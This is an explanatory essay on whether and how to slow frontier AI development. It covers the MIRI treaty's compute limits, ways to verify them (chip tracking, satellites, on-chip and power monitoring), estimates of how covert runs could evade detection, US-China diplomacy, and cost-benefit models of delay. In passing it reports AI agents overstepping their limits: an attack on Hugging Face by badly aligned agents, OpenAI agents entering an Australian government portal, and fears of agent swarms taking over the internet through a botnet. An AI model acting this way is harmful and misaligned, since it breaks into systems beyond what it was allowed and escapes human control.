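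A limit on training compute would restrict what companies build as well as what they sell. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a full treaty around such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform, and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². These limits are low enough that the ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, but the ban on larger ones might last for decades.

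Better algorithms would let developers build stronger models without breaking a compute limit, so the MIRI draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence, but exempts narrow systems such as self-driving cars. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check compliance with such a ban. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to interview them. Interviews would become less useful as AI systems took over the research.

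Governments could instead limit the use of AI to automate AI research, which is the source of the feared feedback loop. Human researchers could continue their work. But inspectors would need to know what the models inside a company were working on, which would be hard to check because the same coding agent can improve both a shopping site and a training method.

Dario Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes his list as starting with bans on certain dangerous uses, followed by testing models for acute risks, a global standards body and perhaps a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a limit on the overall pace would be much harder to reach, because the incentive to break it could be enormous. In his view, an agreement needs either strong verification or terms so modest that breaking them wouldn't give the violator an overwhelming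 military advantage.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed Plan A, which would let AI development continue under joint supervision. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* calls it an arms control deal that would free the United States and China from worrying about each other cutting corners. Supporters of a ban have to show that a ban would work better than Plan A. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book from which the MIRI draft starts, argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book argues much less fully that a treaty is the best way to prevent this.

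### Counting the chips

Most verification plans start with chips, because a frontier model needs thousands of them. Inspectors would have to track new chips, find existing ones, and check how all of them were being used.

New chips are the easiest to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and that only three firms make the special memory AI chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to an approved data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates factory inspections as highly feasible within a year and a secret chip supply chain as very difficult to build. Thieves could still take chips in transit, and no international body yet inspects factories or tracks chips in this way.

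Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI has also counted allegations that chips equivalent to almost 300,000 Nvidia H100s had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025, and the true number smuggled into China is almost certainly higher.

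Governments could demand sales records that Epoch can't see. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that governments could use these records to track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. With 20.2 million chips in existence, about 300,000 would still be missing.

### Looking from above

Large data centres use as much power as a town and need conspicuous cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellite detection is reliable for sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may fail for smaller ones. Epoch has already used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate sites containing 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips, though it looked only for large sites.

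A developer could try to hide a training run by spreading it across many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that this kind of training is becoming more successful, but adds that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose a hidden run.

### Looking inside

Inspectors could use features built into the chips to find out what a data centre is doing. A chip might record its work, or stop working unless the authorities renewed its licence. Scher and colleagues say that remote checks of this kind are at an early stage and that owners might evade them by not updating the chips' software. The treaty they propose would therefore begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site.

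Monitors could also sit outside the chips and measure their power use and network traffic. Chips that are training a large model together exchange data constantly, while chips serving customers usually exchange much less. The pattern might reveal that training was under way without revealing the model's purpose. Inspectors could then rerun a sample of the declared work and check whether the results matched. Researchers have designed methods for this, but no government uses them to police a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten note that, as a last resort, inspectors could cut the power to a known site.

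Inspectors and whistleblowers can discover things that instruments miss. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and leaves tamper-evident cameras behind. An AI inspectorate could do the same, and could also demand to see a suspicious building at short notice. Whistleblowers could reveal a site that nobody suspected, but they may come forward late or never. Vladimir Pasechnik defected and exposed Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons program, about 16 years after it was set up.

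Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report Plan A's estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

### How much could a cheat do?

A hidden project needs enough chips to do something dangerous before anyone finds it. The table shows roughly how long three projects would take, assuming that each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The 16-chip project is the largest that the MIRI draft allows without monitoring. The 10,000-chip project is about the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable, and the 300,000-chip project would use every chip that Plan A's search might miss. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is 100 times the MIRI draft's limit.

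| Hidden chips | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 8 months |
| 300,000 | 2 hours | 8 days |

Real projects would take longer. Chips scattered across many buildings work together less efficiently, and developers use most of their research compute on experiments. If the final training run used only a tenth of research compute, as one estimate suggests it did at OpenAI in 2024, the 10,000-chip project would need more than six years to produce a 10²⁶ FLOP model. The 300,000-chip project would need about 11 weeks, but it would have to use at least 30 sites to keep each one below 10 megawatts. Every site would need builders, electricians and engineers, who might reveal the project.

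Better algorithms would make cheating easier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 14 in six years, which is under the 16-chip cap. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the top of the range of estimates, this would take three years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less compute, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail.

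This is the strongest argument for the most controversial part of the MIRI draft, its restrictions on research. If the restrictions slowed improvement to 1.3-fold a year, the same work would still need about 2,100 chips after six years. But a single discovery could bring that number down faster. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute at once.

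How soon a hidden project could overtake everyone else also depends on how fast the declared projects are moving. Suppose it starts level with them and advances at a quarter of the normal pace. If the agreement has stopped all other work, the hidden project will need four years to get a year of normal progress ahead, so inspectors have that long to find it. If the declared projects also advance at a quarter of the normal pace, it never gets ahead. Rodriguez and Cox make a similar claim for Plan A, that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. The drawback is that the open projects keep approaching the systems that MIRI wants to prevent. If the hidden project's AI began to speed up its own research, the project could also get ahead much sooner.

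A country could also cheat openly, by expelling the inspectors and using the chips it had declared. Arms control specialists call this breakout. With a million H100s, the 10²⁶ FLOP run would take just over two days, or a little over three weeks with the experiments. Other governments would have that long to respond with sanctions, threats or sabotage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger and write that breakout might take a decade or more if the parties dismantled their chips and chip factories, but people would then lose the safe uses of AI that the treaty is meant to preserve.

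### Agreements between companies

American companies could slow down together without waiting for Beijing, but competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on rivals that agree to restrict what they produce. Safety is a poor defence. In 1978 a society of professional engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court rejected the argument and said the engineers should take it to Congress.

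Companies may still lobby together for a law that binds them all, and they can ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a plan. Each can also decide on its own to slow down, even if it hopes the others will follow. Publicly offering to slow down if a rival does is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated similar offers about prices as illegal invitations to collude. Congress could remove the risk by passing an antitrust exemption.

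Companies that agreed to slow down would need a way to check each other. Amodei's plan of September 2026 starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and check whether its safeguards work. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators with enough access could confirm when a training run began, which outsiders can't do for Anthropic's current delay. But the company decides what evaluators may see, and rivals would learn little if the evaluators weren't free to publish their findings.

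Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. If every company had to pass the same tests, none would have to rely on a rival's judgment of what was safe. Competition law also gives companies more room to agree on safety standards than on how fast to develop AI. A voluntary body could refuse to certify a dangerous model, but it couldn't stop a company from training one.

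The companies' main joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these limits how fast the companies develop AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could leave it. A company that broke it might be embarrassed, and could face a lawsuit if it had told investors that it was complying.

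### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use his term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. The two governments will have to agree on harder definitions than this one.

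The United States and China plan to set up an AI incident channel, but they haven't publicly defined an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into the other country's websites. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such break-ins. The channel could still be valuable. If American agents got into a Chinese power grid by accident, as OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government data portal, Washington would need a quick way to tell Beijing that it was not an attack.

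Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he announced instead that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In its account, China said AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific military limits, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article adds that Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. TechRadar's *Trump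 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding.

None of this slows AI development. At the same summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the presidents met. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist yet and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A working incident channel would be one such measure. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

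### "We slow if you do"

A government that won't slow down alone can promise to slow down if its rival does. This promise might be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it works only if each side can detect a breach by the other and respond before the cheater wins.

A conditional promise isn't binding if the rival refuses, so it is easy to offer, even insincerely. A government can set a condition that it knows the other will never meet. Conditions also become harder to satisfy as more parties join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 could take effect only after 44 named states had ratified it, and 30 years later it still hasn't taken effect. A promise to match a few leading rivals step by step would be harder for one holdout to block. Anthropic's decision on evaluators worked this way. It first took a step it could accept even if no rival followed, and OpenAI then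 promised to do the same.

Critics object that a treaty may favour the less scrupulous party. An American engineer who discovered a secret project could tell a newspaper or Congress, while a Chinese engineer who spoke out would risk prison. American cheating would therefore be more likely to come out, even under the same rules. The United States would also give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit. China could catch up to the permitted limit during the halt, and if the treaty then collapsed, the two would restart roughly level.

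The MIRI draft answers part of this objection by supporting each country's own intelligence-gathering, so that Washington wouldn't have to rely on Chinese whistleblowers or an international agency. Beijing has reason to worry too, because if the United States has nine times as much compute as China, it could conceal nine times as much by hiding the same share. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they insist on finding the chips instead of accepting declarations. The objection is therefore more serious for a ban on research, where the checks depend on people being free to talk, than for a limit on chips, which inspectors can count in either country.

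## Should AI development be slowed, stopped or sped up?

A limit on AI development that both countries could verify would still be a mistake if slowing down did more harm than good. Some people want developers to stop before they reach superintelligence, others want them to slow down, and others think any delay would lead to more deaths. Most of their arguments would apply even if the United States had no rival, so a government that could safely slow down might still choose not to.

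### Stopping

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit group that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk signed it and launched xAI less than four months later. Governments took more interest in AI safety, and Britain hosted the first international summit on it that November.

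Dario Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so he doubts researchers could have learned much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The institute's next big statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed the statement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, asked governments in August 2026 to arrange a pause on advanced AI development.

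Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a similar worldwide ban. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is the starting point for the MIRI treaty. They argue that a modern AI gets whatever goals its training happens to produce, because developers don't write those goals themselves. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals could have a reason to get people out of its way, and the ability to do it. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but they argue that nobody would survive this one to learn from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disagrees with them in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), and notes that even they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

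### Slowing down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, a much smaller request than a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, until then a leading advocate of speed, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

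In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan say the letter rests on three claims: that the companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. They aren't certain of any of these claims, so they favour preparations that would have little downside if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

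Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls such preparation "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Many opponents of slowing down admit there are realistic cases in which humanity would survive only if development slowed. Carlsmith replies that their plan for those cases is, in effect, to die. This is a good argument for being able to slow down, but it doesn't settle when to do so.

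Amodei wanted to use them straight away. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models became that powerful could greatly reduce the danger.

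His plan has three steps, which needn't happen in order:

1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators and gives them the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

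Amodei insists that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He also says the United States must keep its lead, and he proposes limits on chips and distillation for that purpose, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The New Indian Express opinion article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei's plan asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a game-theoretic model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a trailing country may sprint while the leader pauses. In the model, the trailing country stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. Amodei could answer that his first two steps only require China to stay behind, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that it probably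 would. But his third step requires China's consent, which is harder to get while the United States is trying to hold China back.

In November Amodei wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first involves a rival. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that every relevant party joined. If Amodei would refuse even then, China isn't what stops him from pausing. He would be building AI because he thinks it is worth the risk, which may be a good reason but doesn't make building it necessary.

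### Not slowing down

Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, argued for faster AI development in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder".

In an essay published on 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg objects to the idea that AI is too dangerous for more than a few organisations to control. Chan and Ortutay (2026) covered the essay for the Associated Press in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, quote him as saying that treating "an extreme concentration of power" as the only safe path "seems inherently problematic". He wants companies to release open-weight models so that billions of people share the benefits. He also wants the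 United States to compete with China and prevent "government tyranny" over AI, according to TechCentral.ie's *Zuckerberg puts quest for superintelligence at centre of personal vision* (2026).

Platformer points out that his requests to government would benefit Meta. Chip controls would hold back its Chinese rivals, looser rules on training data would help it in court, and legal protection for distillation would let it learn from the models of companies ahead of it.

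American officials rely more heavily on the rivalry with China. The New Indian Express quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. If the fear is a hoax, slowing down has no benefit, and even a small disadvantage is reason enough not to do it. In that case, nobody would be giving up safety to win the race either, so officials would not need to defend it as a necessity.

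### The price of a year

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Waiting might bring a better surgeon, but the patient could die first. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive.

Suppose that advanced AI would prevent nearly all deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. A year's delay would then lead to the deaths of 0.75 per cent of people. If only people now alive count, the delay is worth it when it cuts the risk of disaster by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

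The exact figure is slightly lower, because the people who die during the delay would have been saved only if the launch had succeeded. Let P be the risk of disaster from launching now, P′ the risk after a year's delay, and d the share of people who die while waiting. Launching now saves a share 1 − P of the population, and waiting saves (1 − d)(1 − P′). Waiting is therefore better when P − P′ is more than d(1 − P′). With a starting risk of 20 per cent, a cut of 0.6 percentage points is enough.

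The table shows how other assumptions change the threshold. For simplicity, only its second row adjusts for the starting risk.

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents nearly all deaths, and only people now alive count | 0.75 points |
| The same, with a starting risk of 20 per cent | 0.6 points |
| AI prevents only half of deaths | 0.38 points |
| AI has a one-in-five chance of preventing nearly all deaths | 0.15 points |
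| AI prevents nearly all deaths, and ten future people count for each person now alive | 0.07 points |
| The same, and AI would also end a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.17 points |

Counting future people makes the case for waiting much stronger, because extinction would deprive all of them of life, while a year's delay would barely affect them. But the threshold doesn't fall to zero if other dangers could cause extinction in the meantime. With the 0.1 per cent risk in the last row, it never falls below 0.1 points, however many future people are counted. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) concludes that waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the year's other dangers reduce it. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable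 gamble. He also found that selfish people should accept more risk than that, since they have less to lose from extinction than humanity as a whole.

Bostrom's own model makes delay look more harmful than the table does. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live and the same chance of dying every year, which works out at 2.5 per cent. The actual death rate today is about a third of that because so many people are young. A constant rate is a reasonable assumption for a delay of several decades, but it overstates the harm of a one-year pause about threefold.

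It matters less for his most striking result, which compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If success would give people the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years instead of another 40. Launching would then raise life expectancy if the risk of immediate death, x, is below 97 per cent, because (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

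This is a serious argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against slowing development. If the risk of disaster is 10 per cent, a two-year delay only has to reduce it to about 8.6 per cent to save more of the people now alive than would die during the wait. In Bostrom's model, the best choice is often to wait for up to several years when the initial risk is high. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people was the correct approach.

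Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch of AGI, and giving their interests extra weight would favour speed. A treatment for ageing that didn't depend on AGI would favour waiting. He calculates that if people were confident that ageing would soon slow by 90 per cent, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with the same risk of dying that they now face in less than ten. Narrower medical AI could therefore reduce the harm of waiting for AGI.

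A 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, which Bostrom summarises, applies the same trade-off to economic growth. In the model, AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and society decides how long to run it. The best length of time depends heavily on how much people value extra income once they are rich.

Suppose that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in that year, and that AI would make everyone 50 times richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, people should accept up to a 39 per cent risk of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should accept only about 14 per cent, and even unlimited wealth would barely raise that figure. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra income, and Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces deaths.

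Growth can also pay for safety. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that people become more willing to spend on protection as they get richer, so faster growth could shorten the period in which they can build catastrophic technologies but don't yet spend enough to guard against them. This is one of the few arguments for speed that holds up when the interests of future people are counted. It is weaker if the wealth and the dangerous system arrive at the same time.

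### When the pause ends

A pause in training might not stop companies from making chips or finding better algorithms. Developers could then train a far more powerful model as soon as the pause ended. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang.

Suppose the supply of chips doubles each year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute could then grow sixfold a year, so after a two-year pause the next model could use 36 times as much as the last. Bostrom worries that such a jump would be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would have had no chance to adapt to the models in between.

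But without a pause, developers would have had the same 36-fold increase after two years, so the overhang doesn't make the dangerous model arrive sooner. The pause gives people two more years of safety research, but they then meet that model without having seen its weaker predecessors go wrong. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much they would have learned from those predecessors. When the pause ended, a government could raise the limit in steps, allowing a sixfold increase and then a period of testing before the next, though companies with idle chips would lobby hard against it.

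An indefinite pause has a bigger problem, because better hardware and algorithms might eventually let someone build a dangerous system on a home computer. If governments also restricted research, as the MIRI draft does, fewer of these advances would build up during the pause, but governments would have to control far more people.

Altman used the overhang to argue for speed in 2023, writing that reaching AGI sooner would leave less unused compute for a sudden leap. The argument would make sense if the supply of compute grew at the same rate whatever AI companies did. It is less convincing now that his company, OpenAI, has joined an eight-gigawatt data-centre project that would add to that supply.

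### Does safety research need stronger models?

Anthropic said in 2023 that safety researchers had to work on frontier systems, and gave this as a major reason for its existence. Altman wrote the same year that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. If they are right, a pause in developing more capable models would also slow the safety research it was meant to allow time for.

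*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* tests the claim against 477 pieces of safety research published between 2019 and 2025. A language model scored each on whether its main result depended on frontier models, using written criteria that a person had helped to calibrate. Only 2.7 per cent needed a frontier model. Stronger models helped with another 32.9 per cent, but researchers had also established the main result on weaker ones. The remaining 64.4 per cent used weaker models or none.

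Among the most cited quarter of works, the share that needed frontier models rose to 7.3 per cent, and stronger models helped with a further 47.9 per cent. By field, none of the 43 theoretical works needed a frontier model, but 8.9 per cent of the work on controlling and monitoring AI did, since it is hard to test safeguards on a model too weak to get round them.

These figures can't show what researchers would have discovered with better models, or which of the results will matter for superintelligence. Many of the "weaker" models had been at the frontier a few years earlier. The share of work that needed no strong model fell from 88 per cent before 2023 to 61 per cent that year, perhaps because capable chatbots had given researchers something new to study. Progress in capabilities seems to have helped safety research.

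However, a pause wouldn't take those models away. The argument that developers must keep going depends on researchers having little left to learn from the models they already have. Amodei says almost the reverse, calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

In Carlsmith's simple model of this problem, a developer is in danger when its capability frontier (the most advanced AI it has) moves beyond its safety range (the levels of capability it can handle safely). In *AI for AI safety*, he describes two feedback loops, one in which AI helps push the frontier forward and another in which it helps extend the safety range.

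Invented numbers show why the link between the two matters. Put the frontier at 100 and the top of the safety range at 120. If the frontier advances by 10 a month and the range by 5, the frontier overtakes the range in four months, at level 140. What happens at half speed depends on how much safety research relies on new capabilities:

| Safety progress that relies on new capabilities | Monthly growth of the safety range at half speed | When the frontier overtakes it |
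|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5 | After 8 months, at level 140 |
| Half | 3.75 | After 16 months, at level 180 |
| None | 5 | Never |

If all safety progress relies on new capabilities, slowing down only postpones the same accident. If some of it doesn't, slowing down lets the developer get further before it is in danger. The study of 477 works suggests that the first row is wrong for most safety research done so far, but it can't show which of the other two rows is closer to the truth.

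Carlsmith thinks slowing down would be most useful in a "sweet spot", when AI can enormously speed up safety work but cannot yet disempower humanity. Bostrom likewise expects safety progress to be rapid for the first weeks or months after researchers can study an actual AGI, and then to slow. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it.

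This plan makes sense only if developers will stop at that point. They would have to recognise that point, but a reader of *AI for AI safety* objects that safety depends on many things besides a model's capability. They would also have to wait when finishing first looked most valuable, but the company pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks. Going faster now to stop later gives up some safety today in return for a promise that nobody can yet enforce.

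### Who gains from a limit?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing everyone down. The economist George Stigler argued half a century ago that industries tend to gain control of the rules that govern them, and Chinese engineers made a similar complaint about Amodei's plan. But Karpf also calls an unregulated race for customers and investors "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He objects to letting the companies regulate themselves, which is a reason to have someone else write the rules.

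Whether a rule protects the leaders depends on its design. If every developer had to pay for an expensive audit, small companies would suffer most. A cap on capability would instead help followers, who could catch up while the leaders waited at the cap. Amodei has also asked for two things that a company seeking protection would be unlikely to want. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he wants companies that obey the rules to remain liable for harm they cause by carelessness.

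The danger that limits will concentrate political power is harder to prevent through careful design. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, worries about this more than about most of its other drawbacks. Someone has to enforce an international pause, and if safety research on powerful systems continues, someone has to decide who may do it. Bostrom warns that the enforcers could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that an exemption for national security could move AI from civilian companies to armies. A company that slows down on its own creates neither problem, but it can do so only while it is ahead of its competitors.

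Racing could concentrate power too. If the first superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that owner would be more powerful than any inspectorate. Zuckerberg proposes to avoid both outcomes by distributing AI widely, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and some users will remove its safeguards. Wide distribution is therefore safest for models that couldn't do catastrophic harm in anyone's hands, and most supporters of pacing would leave those models alone anyway. For more dangerous models, Carlsmith thinks the right answer could change as people learn more about alignment. He accepts that restraint might at some point sacrifice too much freedom to be worth it, even if a serious risk of losing control of AI remained.

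## Which kinds of acceleration can be justified as defence?

A government or company can speed up some technologies and hold back others, and the order in which they arrive can matter as much as how quickly they do.

### The order of arrival

Suppose a new means of attack will arrive in five years and the defence against it in seven, leaving people exposed for two years. A pause that delays both by three years still leaves two years of exposure, though people have longer to prepare. Doubling the speed of both cuts the exposure to one year but makes it start after two and a half years instead of five. If researchers speed up only the defence, so that it also arrives in five years, there is no exposure.

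Nick Bostrom called this strategy differential technological development in *Superintelligence* (2014). Wen (2024), in *Differential technology development*, quotes his later advice to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce threats to human survival.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) compares the strategy in its title to climate policy, in which getting low-emission technologies sooner reduces the harm from older ones. The paper defines defensive technologies as those that reduce the danger from a risky technology without changing it. Substitutes provide similar benefits at less risk. For AI, secure software would be a defence, and a narrow system that designs drugs could partly substitute for a general one. Better alignment methods belong to neither group, because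 they make the risky technology itself safer.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect more than they threaten. According to Haig's *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto*, the "d" also stands for "decentralized and democratic", since Buterin doesn't want protection to depend on a single powerful authority. In a manifesto published the same year, Marc Andreessen instead called for speeding up technology in general.

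Buterin's strategy also allows for slowing AI down. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested making the developers, deployers and users of AI legally liable for harm. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) reports that he also proposed a worldwide "soft pause", built into industrial hardware, that could cut available compute by 90 to 99 per cent. A pause that slowed only dangerous AI while defensive work continued would be a form of differential development.

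### Defenders first

The largest trial of the idea so far has been in cyber defence. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it wasn't yet willing to release to the public. Anthropic wanted to give defenders "a durable advantage". It said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

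Mythos Preview seems to have found flaws much faster than earlier models. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla later fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. By late May the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software.

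Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic claimed the project had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Outsiders can't check that total, which comes from a survey of some of the partners.

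Repairs have been much slower, at least in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws in such software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, many without outside review, and knew of 629 that they had fixed.

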